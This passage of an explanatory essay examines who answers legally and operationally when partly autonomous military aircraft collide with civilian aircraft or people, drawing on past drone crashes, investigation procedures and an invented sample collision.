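# Accountability when a partly autonomous military aircraft collides with civilians

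## Which aircraft these are and who might answer for a collision

A partly autonomous military aircraft uses software to perform some functions, such as steering or avoiding traffic, without a human command for each action, while people set its task or supervise it. Armed forces have flown such aircraft for decades, first for reconnaissance and later for strikes. The US Air Force now plans a large fleet of uncrewed jets to accompany its crewed fighters. Many of these aircraft eventually share airspace with civil traffic or fly over people uninvolved in the mission.

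When a partly autonomous military aircraft hits a civilian aircraft or comes down on a house, who answers for it depends on military regulations, compensation law, criminal law and international law. Courts, investigators and treaty-makers developed most of those rules for aircraft with a pilot on board. Investigators and courts can't apply them to a partly autonomous aircraft just because it is labelled "autonomous"; they need to know something about what the software and a person were each doing at the time.

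### Autonomy, one function at a time

Flying a military aircraft involves several jobs, and engineers can automate each one separately. Steering is the second-by-second work of holding speed, height and heading. Navigation means choosing a route and keeping to it. With nobody on board to look out, traffic avoidance depends on air traffic controllers, on airspace closed to other aircraft, or on a detect-and-avoid system, which uses sensors and software to find other traffic and keep clear of it. The aircraft also needs an automatic response to lost link, the loss of the radio or satellite connection to the people in charge of it, because nobody can then send it a command. Mission tactics are the choices about where to go and how to manoeuvre to get the task done, and weapons release is a separate job.

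Three American designs show how differently these jobs can fall.

| Function | MQ-9 Reaper | RQ-4 Global Hawk | Collaborative combat aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | A pilot on the ground, by hand or through an autopilot | Software, from take-off to landing | Software |
| Navigation | The pilot | Software follows a stored route, which a person can amend in flight | Software follows a mission plan or works out a path from a broad order |
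| Traffic avoidance | The crew, with air traffic control | Mainly great height, reserved airspace and air traffic control | Little public detail; one software supplier claims re-routing round moving obstacles |
| Lost link | Preset route | Preset route | Preset instructions; little public detail |
| Mission tactics | The crew | People choose what the sensors look at | Software, within a person's order |
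| Weapons | The crew aims and fires | None | Missile tests in 2026; US policy requires room for human judgement over the use of force |

Of these aircraft, the Reaper is under the most direct human control. When one lost power over the Middle East, its crew flew it remotely for nearly ten minutes before a forced landing (White, 2026, *US destroyed a lost Reaper drone after hard landing in Middle East*). If it had hit a house, investigators would have wanted to know what the crew did in that time. A Global Hawk, by contrast, has a supervisor on the ground who oversees the aircraft and can give it orders but doesn't steer it continuously. A bad route may well be the work of whoever loaded the flight plan before take-off.

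These labels can also change during a flight. If a Reaper loses its satellite link to the pilot, it becomes wholly automatic, and it may then be harder for people to correct than a collaborative combat aircraft with a working radio.

### The collaborative combat aircraft and its 2026 flights

Collaborative combat aircraft are the US Air Force's uncrewed, semi-autonomous jets. The first batch has two designs, Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury and General Atomics' YFQ-42A Vengeance. *YFQ-44A collaborative combat aircraft begins flight testing* (Taylor, 2025) relays Anduril's account that the Fury followed mission plans and controlled its own flight on its first flights while an operator stayed "on the loop", meaning watching and able to step in. Military Times (2026) reported that the Vengeance flew for more than four hours under a ground operator's control on its first semi-autonomous mission, using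 software from a third company, Collins Aerospace.

That third company matters because these jets carry two layers of software. Flight-control software keeps the aircraft in the air and pointing the right way, while mission autonomy software sits above it and determines where the aircraft should go next. Different firms can write the two layers. The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI’s Hivemind and Anduril’s Lattice AIs* (2026) describes how engineers connected Hivemind, a mission system from the firm Shield AI, to the Fury's flight-control software and tested both Hivemind and Anduril's own Lattice in one flight. Shield AI says Hivemind supports re-routing around moving obstacles and coordinating tactics with other aircraft (Taylor, 2026, *Autonomy software flight test completed on YFQ-44A aircraft by Shield AI*). This is a supplier's description of what the product should do, and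 it includes no success rate.

In early October 2026 an F-22 pilot took command of a Fury in the air. D'Urso's *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (2026) reports that the pilot issued "high-level tactical directives" to a single aircraft, whose software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* says the pilot did this "rather than flying it directly". A year earlier, an F-22 pilot had used a tablet to command an older drone, the MQ-20 Avenger, over Nevada, according to Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025). D'Urso also reports that crewed fighters flew alongside both new designs in the summer of 2026 without controlling either. This matters for assigning responsibility, because a drone flying beside a fighter is not necessarily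 under the fighter pilot's command.

Then, on 26 October, several collaborative combat aircraft flew in formation and practised tactics against air targets beyond visual range, all under Hivemind (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*). Defense Daily's *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says* reports Shield AI's claim that the same software had carried out the F-22 pilot's directives. The company did not disclose how many aircraft flew or which model, according to UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*. It also expects the Air Force to eventually fly a sortie, update the software overnight and fly again the next day. Two accidents on consecutive days could then involve the same airframe but different software.

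Almost everything public about these flights is an announcement of success from the Air Force or its suppliers. These announcements show that a pilot can give a broad order and leave the aircraft to carry it out. They are poor evidence of how often the software makes mistakes, and one YFQ-42A has already crashed.

The US Navy has also tested partly autonomous jets. NAVAIR (2026), the Navy's aviation procurement command, described a trial in which a simulated F/A-18 acted as mission lead and directed real BQM-177A jets to defend patrol areas. The jets responded by themselves, out of sight of the remote-control operator.

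The Air Force wants 500 combat-ready collaborative combat aircraft by 2032 and 1,000 in all, Stassis reported. Indian Defense News' *Collaborative Combat Aircraft History* (2026) says more than 150 aircraft of the first designs should arrive before the end of the decade. It also reports that the Vengeance first launched a missile, against a digital target, in November 2026. The 2027 budget request includes $996.5 million to buy aircraft and $1.37 billion for research and development, according to UA.News. Much of the testing so far has taken place over the deserts of California and Nevada, where a crash would endanger few people, but a fleet of 1,000 will have to train and travel in busier places.

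### What counts as a civilian collision

In a mid-air collision, two or more aircraft "come into unplanned contact during flight" (Wikipedia, *List of mid-air collisions*). A civilian collision includes such contact between a military aircraft and a civilian one, and also a military aircraft falling on people or property on the ground. Collisions are unplanned, so nobody chose the victim. In a deliberate strike, somebody decides to use force against a target, and the law of targeting governs that decision even when the target turns out to be civilian. That law also covers a missile that kills a bystander. If an armed drone runs into an airliner while flying to a strike, that is still a collision, because the contact was unplanned.

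Some military accidents harm civilians without physical contact. In May 2026 a medical flight in New Mexico lost its GPS signal while an Air Force unit was testing jamming about a hundred miles away, and the aeroplane struck a mountain, killing all four on board. Truthout's *Pentagon Seemingly Caused a Medevac Plane to Crash, Killing Everyone Onboard* links the crash to the jamming, though the official investigation had so far published only preliminary findings. The case raises many of the same questions about care and compensation, but it isn't a collision with a military aircraft.

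### The record so far

The best-known near miss was over Kabul on 30 August 2004. A German army Luna, a 40 kg reconnaissance drone, passed under the left wing of an Ariana Afghan Airlines Airbus A300 with about 100 people on board. The airliner's wake threw the drone out of control, and it crashed. According to FlightGlobal's *Incidents between UAVs and helicopters in Afghanistan and Iraq prompt action*, a NATO general, Elia Baldazzi, said the gap was less than 50 metres and blamed the control tower for not following standard procedures. The German magazine Der Spiegel used the drone's video to estimate a gap of less than two metres, according to Kirell, in *Terrifying*. The drone's manufacturer said the airliner had left its course without telling ground control.

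None of these accounts blames the drone's crew, which suits the people who gave them, and outsiders had little to check them against. According to Der Spiegel, as cited by AVweb, the accident report classified the video as secret. It drew wide attention only in 2013, after the German defence ministry had dropped another drone programme because it lacked anti-collision technology.

Drones have also hit other aircraft. Baldazzi counted three collisions between drones and helicopters in south-west Asia, at a time when some 775 drones were operating in Afghanistan and Iraq; FlightGlobal mentions no deaths in them. In August 2011 a US Army Shadow drone struck a C-130 military transport over Afghanistan, and the transport landed safely. According to StrategyPage's *Attrition* (2011), the Army was then developing a ground-based radar system to warn drone operators, who were otherwise "blind" to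 the traffic around them. In March 2023 two military aircraft collided over the Black Sea when a Russian Su-27 fighter struck the propeller of a US Reaper drone, according to the Pentagon's account in Rosenberg's *US UAV downed in Black Sea following mid-air collision*.

On 3 October 2006 a Belgian B-Hunter drone serving with a European Union force in Congo lost both engines just after take-off from Kinshasa and crashed, killing one woman on the ground and injuring at least three other people. FlightGlobal reported that this was believed to be the first time a military drone had accidentally killed a civilian. It also noted that the B-Hunter was remotely piloted for take-off and landing, so a person was flying it when the engines stopped. Belgian officials spoke of a "technical failure", and the inquiry into why both engines failed at once was still open when FlightGlobal's *Belgian B-Hunters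 damaged, but no link with fatal crash* appeared.

Ten weeks earlier, another B-Hunter had crashed near the same city, setting a house on fire and injuring five people, as Statewatch's *EU/Congo* reported. A gunman with a Kalashnikov had shot it down, according to FlightGlobal, so that crash is not evidence of a fault in the aircraft or an error by its crew.

No fatal mid-air collision between an uncrewed military aircraft and a crewed civilian one has been publicly confirmed, but several events come close. In 2017 a civilian quadcopter hit a crewed US Army Black Hawk over New York, and the helicopter landed safely, as Smithsonian magazine's *Army Blackhawk Collides With Drone Over NYC* reported. The same year, a small passenger aeroplane reportedly struck a drone over Quebec City. Smithsonian magazine's *It Finally Happened* described this as the first known case for a commercial aircraft,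 if confirmed, but nothing ties the drone to an armed force. In 2021 a Canadian police drone and a Cessna collided near an airport north of Toronto, and the Cessna landed with major damage. This may be the closest match, because police aircraft, like military ones, are state aircraft, to which most international civil aviation rules do not apply. The collision at Washington in January 2025, which killed 67 people, involved a military helicopter and an airliner, both crewed.

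The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that none has occurred, because militaries classify reports, as the German military did after Kabul, and small drones that vanish in war zones leave few traces. The campaign group Drone Wars UK tracks crashes of large military drones in its *Drone Crash Database*, but it last updated the list in June 2024, before any collaborative combat aircraft had flown.

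### Who may answer, and in what sense

The supervisor is the obvious person to question, being nearest to events. Depending on the aircraft, the supervisor may be someone at a console or a fighter pilot who has other duties. The mission planner chose the route and wrote the instructions for a lost link. The commander ordered the flight and accepted its risks. For some early exercises with the Fury, the chain of command ran through the Experimental Operations Unit under Air Combat Command, according to a photograph caption from Air Force Materiel Command. An approving authority declared the aircraft fit to fly or cleared the flight in that airspace, and these two approvals may come from different offices. Suppliers built the airframe and wrote the software. Air traffic control may have been keeping other aircraft away, or may have mistakenly believed it was. The state might answer for most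 of these people, because it owns the aircraft and employs its crew.

A near miss at Cologne/Bonn Airport on 18 February 2026 shows how many people can be involved in even a simple flight. The Bundeswehr, Germany's armed forces, was training soldiers to counter drones when its practice drone, a 1.89 kg off-the-shelf quadcopter, came within 9 metres horizontally and 28 metres vertically of a landing Boeing 737. Airways reconstructed the sequence from the interim report of the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation bureau. The air navigation provider had approved the flights a month before. The exercise leader telephoned the tower, asked for warnings about rescue helicopters and posted lookouts for them. A controller opened the written clearance, found no restriction on airliners flying by instruments, and passed that interpretation on to the colleague who relieved her. The remote pilot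 saw the 737 coming, made the drone climb, and watched on his screen as the airliner passed beneath it.

Everyone there could point to a permission, a phone call or a document. Responsibility was already spread across several people and two organisations, even though a person was flying the aircraft and no software had chosen the flight path. The fact that several people made the decisions leading to a collision is therefore not by itself a sign that autonomy has changed anything.

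"Responsible" can also mean five different things in such a case, and a person or body can be responsible in one sense but not in the others.

Causing harm is a matter of fact, and a failed engine, a line of code or a gunman can do it. Operational accountability is the duty of named people in the armed force to answer for how the aircraft was approved, planned, supervised and flown, and someone who fails in those tasks can lose a qualification or a command. Legal accountability consists of civil liability, criminal guilt and state responsibility. Civil liability is a duty to pay the victims, and it often falls on a government or a company rather than on the individual who made the mistake. Criminal guilt requires a person's own conduct and a blameworthy state of mind, such as intent or recklessness, or in some offences serious negligence. State responsibility arises when a state breaches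 a duty under international law, and the state must then make reparation. The conduct of its armed forces counts as its own, even when they exceed their orders.

A government can compensate a victim's family even if every crew member keeps a clean record, and a supervisor can lose their post over a flight for which no court would convict anyone. Software can cause a death, but it cannot pay compensation or lose a job. Those who call for meaningful human control want, in part, to ensure that a person can always be held accountable for what the software does.

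Accident investigators usually look only for causes. The BFU's interim report on Cologne gives the separation to the metre and the time to the second, but the bureau states that its inquiry is not meant to establish blame, liability or claims.

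## Finding out who or what was in control

Before anyone can assign responsibility for a collision, investigators have to establish which functions the software was performing, what the supervisor could see, and what the supervisor could still have changed. Most of the records that would show this belong to the armed force and its suppliers, who also have the most to lose from the findings, so it matters who runs the inquiry and how much of it the victims are allowed to read.

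### Who investigates

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a civilian agency independent of both the armed forces and the aviation regulator, investigates accidents involving civil aircraft, including collisions with military ones. If a military drone crashes into a house without hitting another aircraft, the armed force normally investigates its own accident, so the relatives of anyone killed in the house may have to rely on the military's inquiry rather than an independent one.

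The US Air Force usually holds two inquiries after a serious crash. A safety board investigates first, largely in confidence, to find the cause and prevent a repeat. An accident board then investigates for legal purposes and writes a public report. After a Global Hawk crashed in California in March 1999, a safety board investigated first, according to Aviation Week's *MARCH 29 CRASH of the No. 2 Global Hawk UAV*. The accident board's findings came out that December.

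Another Global Hawk broke up over California in June 2017. The *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on that crash states that such a board must inquire into all the facts, write a report that the Air Force can publish, and preserve evidence for lawsuits, compensation claims and disciplinary action. A colonel led the board, which also included a maintenance officer, a legal adviser, a pilot and a recorder. A navigation engineer and a medical officer advised them. The deputy commander of Air Combat Command, which operates reconnaissance aircraft, appointed the colonel almost eight months after the crash.

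An inquiry by insiders can still produce embarrassing findings. After a T-38C training jet crashed in Alabama in May 2026, the Air Force published its board's conclusions in less than six months. The board found that maintenance errors had let a pin work loose in the tail, after which both horizontal stabilisers tore off (D'Urso, 2026, *T-38C Lost Both Horizontal Stabilizers Before Crashing in Alabama, Investigation Finds*).

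In the UK, the director general of the Defence Safety Authority, the defence ministry's safety regulator, can convene a service inquiry under section 343 of the Armed Forces Act 2006. The director general convened one 12 days after a Watchkeeper, the British Army's reconnaissance drone, was lost off Wales in February 2017, and the panel's job was to investigate and "make recommendations in order to prevent recurrence" (Defence Safety Authority, *Loss of Watchkeeper (WK043) Unmanned Air Vehicle over Cardigan Bay*, 2019). The government published the report two years after the crash to inform the chain of command and the public (Ministry of Defence, *Service Inquiry report into the Loss of Watchkeeper (WK043) Unmanned Air Vehicle*, 2019).

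### Confidential testimony and what it costs families

Safety boards depend on people admitting mistakes. A supervisor who dismissed an alert, or an engineer who skipped a test, has good reason to keep quiet if a disciplinary panel or jury could hear the admission. The US military can therefore promise witnesses that it will use what they tell a safety board only to prevent accidents. A legal protection called privilege generally keeps these statements out of court, disciplinary files and public view.

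Keeping witnesses' statements to the safety board confidential is reasonable for the sake of future crews, whose lives may be saved by candid testimony. However, the victims' families may never be able to read the frankest account of how their relatives died. The safety board can pass its factual material to the accident board, but the accident board has to interview witnesses again, perhaps months later, when they know that their answers can be used against them.

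Besides privilege, families face a federal statute that bars courts from considering the accident investigator's opinion about the cause as evidence in a civil or criminal case, or treating it as an admission of liability. The 2017 Global Hawk report quotes this statute before its summary. A family can read the investigator's conclusion in full and still have to prove the cause in court. To do that, they need the underlying records and an expert who can interpret them, and there may be few experts on mission autonomy software outside the firms that wrote it.

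British families face a different difficulty because the Ministry of Defence can redact a contractor's technical details from a crash report. When software contributes to a death, those details may well be the explanation the family wants. In 2019 somebody used freedom of information law to request the report on WK050, a Watchkeeper that had crashed the year before. The Ministry of Defence (2019) released it with redactions to protect personal data, relations with allies and a contractor's technical details. Officials accepted that disclosure would promote openness, but decided that the harm to suppliers' commercial interests outweighed this.

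### Two inquiries into one collision: Washington, January 2025

On 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter on a training flight collided with an American Airlines regional jet about to land at Reagan National Airport in Washington. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The case shows how civilian and military investigators can handle the same collision, but it is not evidence about autonomy software because both aircraft had pilots on board.

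The NTSB investigated largely in public. At its 2025 hearings, it released a cockpit transcript, interviews and thousands of pages of documents, which NZ Herald's *Crash probe* summarises. The Army's helicopters had to stay below 200 feet (61 metres) in that airspace, but their altimeters gave false readings, and the aircraft collided at about 85 metres. A helicopter crew member called the radio quality "crappy". One controller was handling both helicopters and jets. Before the crash, a regional manager at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation and runs air traffic control, had blocked a proposal to move the helicopter route because it was "too political". In its final report, in January 2026, the NTSB blamed the crash largely on a series of FAA failures.

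The Army gave the families much less. In 2025, 168 relatives and friends of the victims wrote to the Army Secretary that they had had no meaningful dialogue with officials since a short briefing in the first days. According to Horton's *Army lacks accountability in D.C. air disaster, families say*, the Army cited its own safety investigation, the NTSB's lead role and litigation as reasons for disclosing so little. Its investigators finished their report in May 2026. The Army showed it to many of the families after months of daily pressure on social media, and the contents became public only in October, when Reuters and the Associated Press saw copies.

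*US Army report cites systematic failures in 2025 helicopter and jet collision* (Military Times, 2026), a Reuters story, describes an Army report that identified two broken radio transmissions as the key factor. They left the helicopter crew without critical details from the tower. The Army report also found that many of the battalion's helicopters, including this one, had no traffic alert and collision avoidance system, and that crews repeatedly failed to fly their minimum hours. An Army working group with the FAA had not discussed near misses. Controllers had used non-standard terms and given incomplete traffic advisories.

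*Army identifies systemic failures behind D.C. midair collision* (2026), an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, says the Army report largely reinforced the NTSB's conclusions but focused on how the tower controller could have prevented the crash, while the NTSB had focused on warnings the FAA missed over several years. The Army's investigators did not clear the Army, and the lieutenant general who wrote the report blamed "breakdowns across all layers of conflict management". The families' complaint is therefore stronger as a criticism of the Army's secrecy than of its findings. Before the Army report came out, the government had acknowledged failures by both the helicopter crew and the controllers (Al Jazeera, 2025).

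One disputed detail shows why investigators need exact evidence. The helicopter was not broadcasting its position through ADS-B Out, equipment that sends an aircraft's location to controllers and other traffic. In December 2025 a House subcommittee reported that the equipment was turned off, according to WTOP News' *Congressional report critical of military actions in January crash near Reagan National* (2025). The later Army report attributed the lack of a broadcast to improper maintenance. If somebody switched the equipment off, investigators should question the crew and whoever wrote the policy that allowed it, but if a maintenance error disabled it, they should question the mechanics and the people who inspected their work. Even for a single piece of equipment with a simple job, more than a year and a half passed before the public heard the second explanation.

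### The evidence and who holds it

For almost every function of a partly autonomous aircraft, investigators have to ask who or what was in control. Much of the evidence is in data rather than the wreckage. The organizations listed here are likely to hold that data, but contracts and control arrangements vary.

| Evidence | What it can settle | Who probably holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Flight log | Height, speed, control movements and the active software mode | The armed force; the manufacturer may have to decode it |
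| Link log | When the connection dropped and returned, and which commands got through | The armed force and any satellite operator |
| Software version and settings | Exactly which code was running | The armed force and each software supplier |
| Mission file | The route, heights and lost-link instructions, and who entered them | The unit that planned the flight |
| Sensor data | What the radar or cameras detected and what the software did with it | The armed force and the sensor's supplier |
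| Recording of the supervisor's display | What the supervisor could see, and when | The ground station or the controlling fighter's unit |
| Radio and radar recordings | Warnings, instructions and the paths of both aircraft | Air traffic control and the armed force |
| Approvals and risk decisions | What people knew before take-off | Commanders, approving authorities and suppliers |

Some of this evidence is easily lost. The Global Hawk that crashed in March 1999 erased its classified data as it went down, according to Thompson in Time magazine. That is a sensible precaution over enemy territory, but after a crash at home it could destroy part of a family's case. Software updates can also overwrite evidence. If engineers update the fleet overnight, as Shield AI expects the Air Force to do eventually, investigators who arrive the next morning will need a sealed copy of the code that was running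 the day before.

A lost link makes an investigation harder because the records on the ground stop when the connection does. In August 2011 a communications-relay version of the Global Hawk lost all its data links over Afghanistan. Radar showed it flying on until ordinary turbulence upset it and it fell from 51,000 feet. *Questions Remain over Cause of Global Hawk Crash* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2012) reports that the controller had followed the correct procedures and that investigators never found a clear cause. If investigators cannot recover a recorder from the aircraft, they may not learn why it flew as it did, even when they know its path.

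Investigators may also be unable to recover the wreckage. A Reaper crashed in Africa in November 2023 after its engine lost fuel flow. The Air Force couldn't recover the aircraft, so the board traced the problem to the fuel control unit but couldn't identify the specific fault inside it, according to Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Abbreviated Accident Investigation Report Released* (2025). After a British Watchkeeper was lost in February 2017, searchers found only fragments on the shore, Cambrian News reported. The inquiry still concluded that moisture in an airspeed sensor had given the automatic controls false readings, which caused the aircraft to stall.

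Suppliers often reach the evidence first. On the day a YFQ-42A crashed in April 2026, its manufacturer announced that it was already investigating and gathering data (General Atomics, *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident*, 2026). The company knew the aircraft best and had good reason to want it fixed, but after a fatal collision it might also be a defendant. An outside investigator would therefore want to copy the data before the company's engineers worked on it.

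The organisations that build and operate an aircraft may not fully understand it. After the two Watchkeeper crashes of 2017, the former head of the Defence Safety Authority criticised Thales, the manufacturer, and the Ministry of Defence for "not fully understanding how the Watchkeeper works", according to Janes. He also said they had made too little use of simulation and data and had given crews a needlessly complex aircraft.

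### Reconstructing the flight moment by moment

Investigators begin by putting the records on a common clock. The aircraft, the control station and the tower have separate clocks, and a difference of a few seconds can reverse the apparent order of an alert and a command. Investigators then divide the flight at each point where something changed, such as a new software mode, a lost connection, a detection or an order. For each point, they record which function was automatic, what the human saw, and what the human could still change.

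Investigators can't rely on who was nominally flying to work out which functions were automatic. In the 2017 Global Hawk crash, a contractor's pilot in Palmdale controlled the aircraft, an Air Force crew at Beale Air Force Base monitored the flight, and an Air Force representative at Edwards had authorised it. About 49 minutes after take-off, one of the navigation units began to produce false data. The navigation system failed to detect this, and the aircraft rolled almost upside down, dived and broke up. The pilot was in control of the flight in an ordinary sense but had not chosen the roll. Two other navigation units might have helped, but standard procedure was to disable them after take-off, and the investigation board's president found that this contributed substantially to the crash.

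What the human saw can differ a great deal from what was happening, as a British inquiry into the crash of a crewed aircraft, a three-engined Royal Navy Merlin helicopter, shows. LBC's *Royal Navy pilot, 31, died in helicopter crash* recounts that a part broke in the fuel pump of engine two, and the helicopter slowed engines one and three, as designed. The crew had no indication of which engine was faulty, so they mistook the two slowed engines for the broken ones. Within 21 seconds the handling pilot had said three times that they were flying on one engine. At 70 seconds the commander mentioned shutting down the remaining engines; then the switches went to "off", the helicopter fell into the sea and one pilot died. From the engine log alone, it would look as if the crew had shut down working engines for no reason, so investigators also need to know what indications the crew had to understand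 why it seemed sensible.

Investigators establish what the human could still change by listing the available commands and working out how long each would have needed to take effect. A command to reroute the aircraft cannot prevent a crash if the link is down or the turn takes longer than the time left. They can also run the recorded data through the aircraft's software in a simulator, change one input or command, and see whether the aircraft still crashes. This gives better evidence than asking a witness what would have happened, provided the simulator uses the software version that was on the aircraft.

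The Watchkeeper WK050 crash shows the value of examining the software's and the pilot's actions together. On 13 June 2018 the drone touched down too far along the runway at Aberporth in west Wales, and its computer did not register that it had landed. Near the end of the runway the software abandoned the landing and increased power, and the drone climbed. The pilot cut the engine at 12 metres. The drone glided over a road and hit a tree near a school, 900 metres beyond its intended landing point. Forces News' *Military Drone Crashed Into A Tree In Wales, MOD Report Reveals* (2019) quotes the official finding that the aircraft would otherwise "have completed its automatic go-around", after which the crew could have commanded another approach.

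| Moment | What the software was doing | What the pilot could still change |
|---|---|---|
| Touchdown | Landing the aircraft, without registering the ground | Little public detail |
| End of the runway | Abandoning the landing and adding power | Leave the software to climb, or cut the engine |
| 12 metres up | Climbing away for another attempt | Same choice; the pilot cut the engine |
| After the engine stopped | Gliding without power | Very little |

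The pilot's command to cut the engine was the last decision before the crash, and without it the drone would probably have landed safely on a later attempt. But the software had put the pilot in that position by failing to detect a landing. Whether the command was careless depends largely on what the display showed in those few seconds, and investigators who don't examine the display will tend to blame the pilot. If it clearly reported an automatic climb, the pilot overrode a safe manoeuvre. Otherwise, the pilot saw an aircraft leaving the ground when it should have been stopping, with a road ahead.

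In 2014 another Watchkeeper had crashed at the same airport after the opposite error. According to Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper report details crash factors*, its system wrongly registered a landing during its final approach and pitched the aircraft into the ground. In 2018 the faulty detection kept the aircraft flying for longer, which gave the pilot a chance to intervene.

### A miscalculation and a stray signal

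The YFQ-42A crash is the simplest case of faulty software, and the most relevant to the new jets. The aircraft crashed shortly after taking off from a General Atomics airport in California on 6 April 2026. Nobody was hurt. *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (General Atomics, 2026) reports that a joint review by the company and the Air Force found that the autopilot had got the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity wrong. An autopilot uses those figures to decide how far to move the control surfaces, so an error can make it correct too much or too little. Engineers changed the software, and YFQ-42A flights had resumed by 21 May, as Defense One (2026) also reported.

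The fault behind the YFQ-42A crash was in the autopilot, which is part of the flight-control layer. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) notes that this autopilot is separate from the mission autonomy software, which other suppliers write. In Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (2026), the president of General Atomics' aircraft business described it as a newly designed, high-performance autopilot made for the prototype. A victim who sued over the mission autonomy software, or "AI pilot", would therefore have named the wrong product and possibly the wrong company.

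A court would need more than the one-sentence cause that was published. Somebody might have loaded the wrong fuel weight, the software might have mishandled a correct figure, or testing might have missed an unusual combination of the two. The software fix suggests that the software was at least partly at fault, but not who should have caught the error. The Air Force was content with the outcome. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs its fighter programmes, said it had set up the programme to learn, even from "failing forward". That attitude would be harder to defend if an aircraft crashed in a town instead of an empty desert.

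The Global Hawk that crashed in 1999 obeyed a genuine command that was meant for something else. It was at 41,000 feet over the China Lake range, about 20 minutes into its flight from Edwards Air Force Base. A team at the Nellis range, more than 250 km away, was testing a flight-termination signal, which orders an aircraft to destroy itself if it goes out of control. The Global Hawk received the signal, shut down its engine, rolled over and dived into the desert. Thompson reported that it could not distinguish the other team's command from one from its own team.

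The system relied on radio tones. According to the manufacturer's account, reported by Norris, the aircraft would return to land if it lost a constant monitoring tone. Another tone armed the termination system, and a further signal prevented it from activating. The manufacturer said the aircraft lost this protective signal when it banked. The Associated Press (1999) reported the Air Force accident board's conclusion that the aircraft had flown so high that it lost the signal from Edwards and picked up the next strongest, from Nellis. But FlightGlobal reported that no termination transmitter at Edwards was operating during the flight. Depending on which account is right, the weak point was the aircraft's antenna coverage, the choice of altitude or the way the Edwards range was run.

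All the accounts agree that the Nellis signal brought the aircraft down. The rules required teams to coordinate their frequencies only within a single training area, and Edwards and Nellis were in different ones. An Air Force major said that the circumstances were unusual and that no one was to blame. This may be fair to the people on duty, who followed the rules, but someone had written a rule that covered only one range for an aircraft that could receive signals from far outside it. If the wreck had hit a house, investigators looking only for a faulty part or a disobedient crew would have found neither. The Air Force later modified the procedures, and NASA lists the crash among the events that led to a new termination system.

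### The sample case

The following collision is invented.

A semi-autonomous military jet is flying at 400 knots when it loses its link to its supervisor. As instructed, it follows a preset return route, but somebody has entered the route's height 1,000 feet too low. A light aeroplane with two people aboard is approaching head-on at 120 knots. The jet's radar detects it at 8 nautical miles, but the software discards the track, so it no longer treats the detection as an aircraft to avoid. With 12 seconds left, the link returns and the supervisor receives an alert. The aircraft collide, and both people in the light aeroplane die. Before the flight, the supplier had reported that the sensor performed poorly against small aircraft, and a commander had accepted the risk.

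Two aircraft approaching head-on at 400 and 120 knots (nautical miles an hour) close at 520 knots, so they close a gap of 8 nautical miles in about 55 seconds. They are still about 1.7 nautical miles apart when the alert arrives.

| Moment | What was automatic | What people could see | What people could still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before take-off | Nothing yet | The mission file and the supplier's warning | The height, the sensor, the route or the decision to fly |
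| Link lost | Steering, navigation and traffic avoidance | That the link was down, but nothing new from the jet | Nothing on the jet; perhaps a call to air traffic control |
| 55 seconds left | The same; the radar detects the aeroplane and the software discards it | Nothing from the jet | Nothing on the jet |
| 12 seconds left | The same | The alert | Perhaps the jet's path, if an order could take effect in time |

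If the collision happened in the United States, the NTSB would investigate because the light aeroplane was civilian. The supervisor might also give a military safety board a confidential statement that the families might never read.

Investigators can work out whom the inquiry needs to cover by considering what would have happened if one fact at a time had been different. With the correct height in the mission file, the jet would have passed 1,000 feet above the aeroplane, which points to whoever planned and checked the route. If the software had kept the aeroplane's track, the jet would have had most of a minute to turn, climb or descend, so investigators need to question the engineers who set the rule for discarding tracks. The commander knew of this weakness and could have kept the jet away from light aircraft until somebody fixed it. The supervisor was the only person dealing with the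 jet in its last minute, but had control for at most 12 seconds of that time.

Investigators can find all this out if the jet's log records every radar detection, because it will show that the radar detected the aeroplane at 8 nautical miles and that the software discarded the detection. If the log was designed to record only the tracks that the software kept, the aeroplane will not appear in it, and investigators may wrongly conclude that the radar never detected it.

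## Judging whether the flight was careful enough

A complete record of a collision shows only what each person and program did. To decide whether anyone was careless, an investigator or a court has to compare the flight with some standard. Military aircraft are exempt from many civil aviation rules, so it isn't obvious which standard to use.

A military operator that is exempt from a civil rule still has the ordinary duty to take reasonable care. FLYING Magazine's *U.S. Government Admits Fault in D.C. Midair Collision* reports that when a victim's family sued over the Washington collision, the US government admitted that it "owed a duty of care to plaintiffs, which it breached". In a negligence case, breaking a safety rule is usually strong evidence of carelessness, while following every rule is a good but not a complete defence.

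### Which rules bind a military aircraft

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, writes detailed standards for civil aircraft under the Chicago Convention of 1944, the founding treaty of international civil aviation. Those standards do not apply to state aircraft. Article 3(d) of the treaty instead requires governments to have "due regard for the safety of navigation of civil aircraft" when they issue regulations for their state aircraft.

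The wording of Article 3(d) places the duty on the government that writes the regulations rather than on a pilot or supervisor. A government that sent drones across airline routes with no means of avoiding other aircraft would arguably breach the article even if there were no collision. The case for a breach of this article would be weaker if a supervisor disobeyed sensible regulations and caused a crash.

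The treaty does not define due regard, and states interpret it differently. Maluf-Mas (2025), in the American University International Law Review, compares the Russian and American arguments over the Reaper drone that a Russian fighter struck above the Black Sea in 2023. Russia complained that the drone's transponder (the radio that identifies an aircraft to radar) was off near a zone Russia had declared. The United States accused the Russian pilots of unsafe manoeuvres in airspace open to everyone. Maluf-Mas wants ICAO to set common requirements for transponders, contact with air traffic control and minimum distances.

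The American interpretation is in the Department of Defense's *Use of International Airspace by U.S. Military Aircraft* (2015), an instruction that covers airspace beyond any country's territory. Routine flights from one place to another normally follow ICAO flight procedures. When that is impractical or incompatible with the mission, the aircraft's commander must meet at least one of several conditions for keeping clear of other traffic. For an uncrewed aircraft, the main options are:

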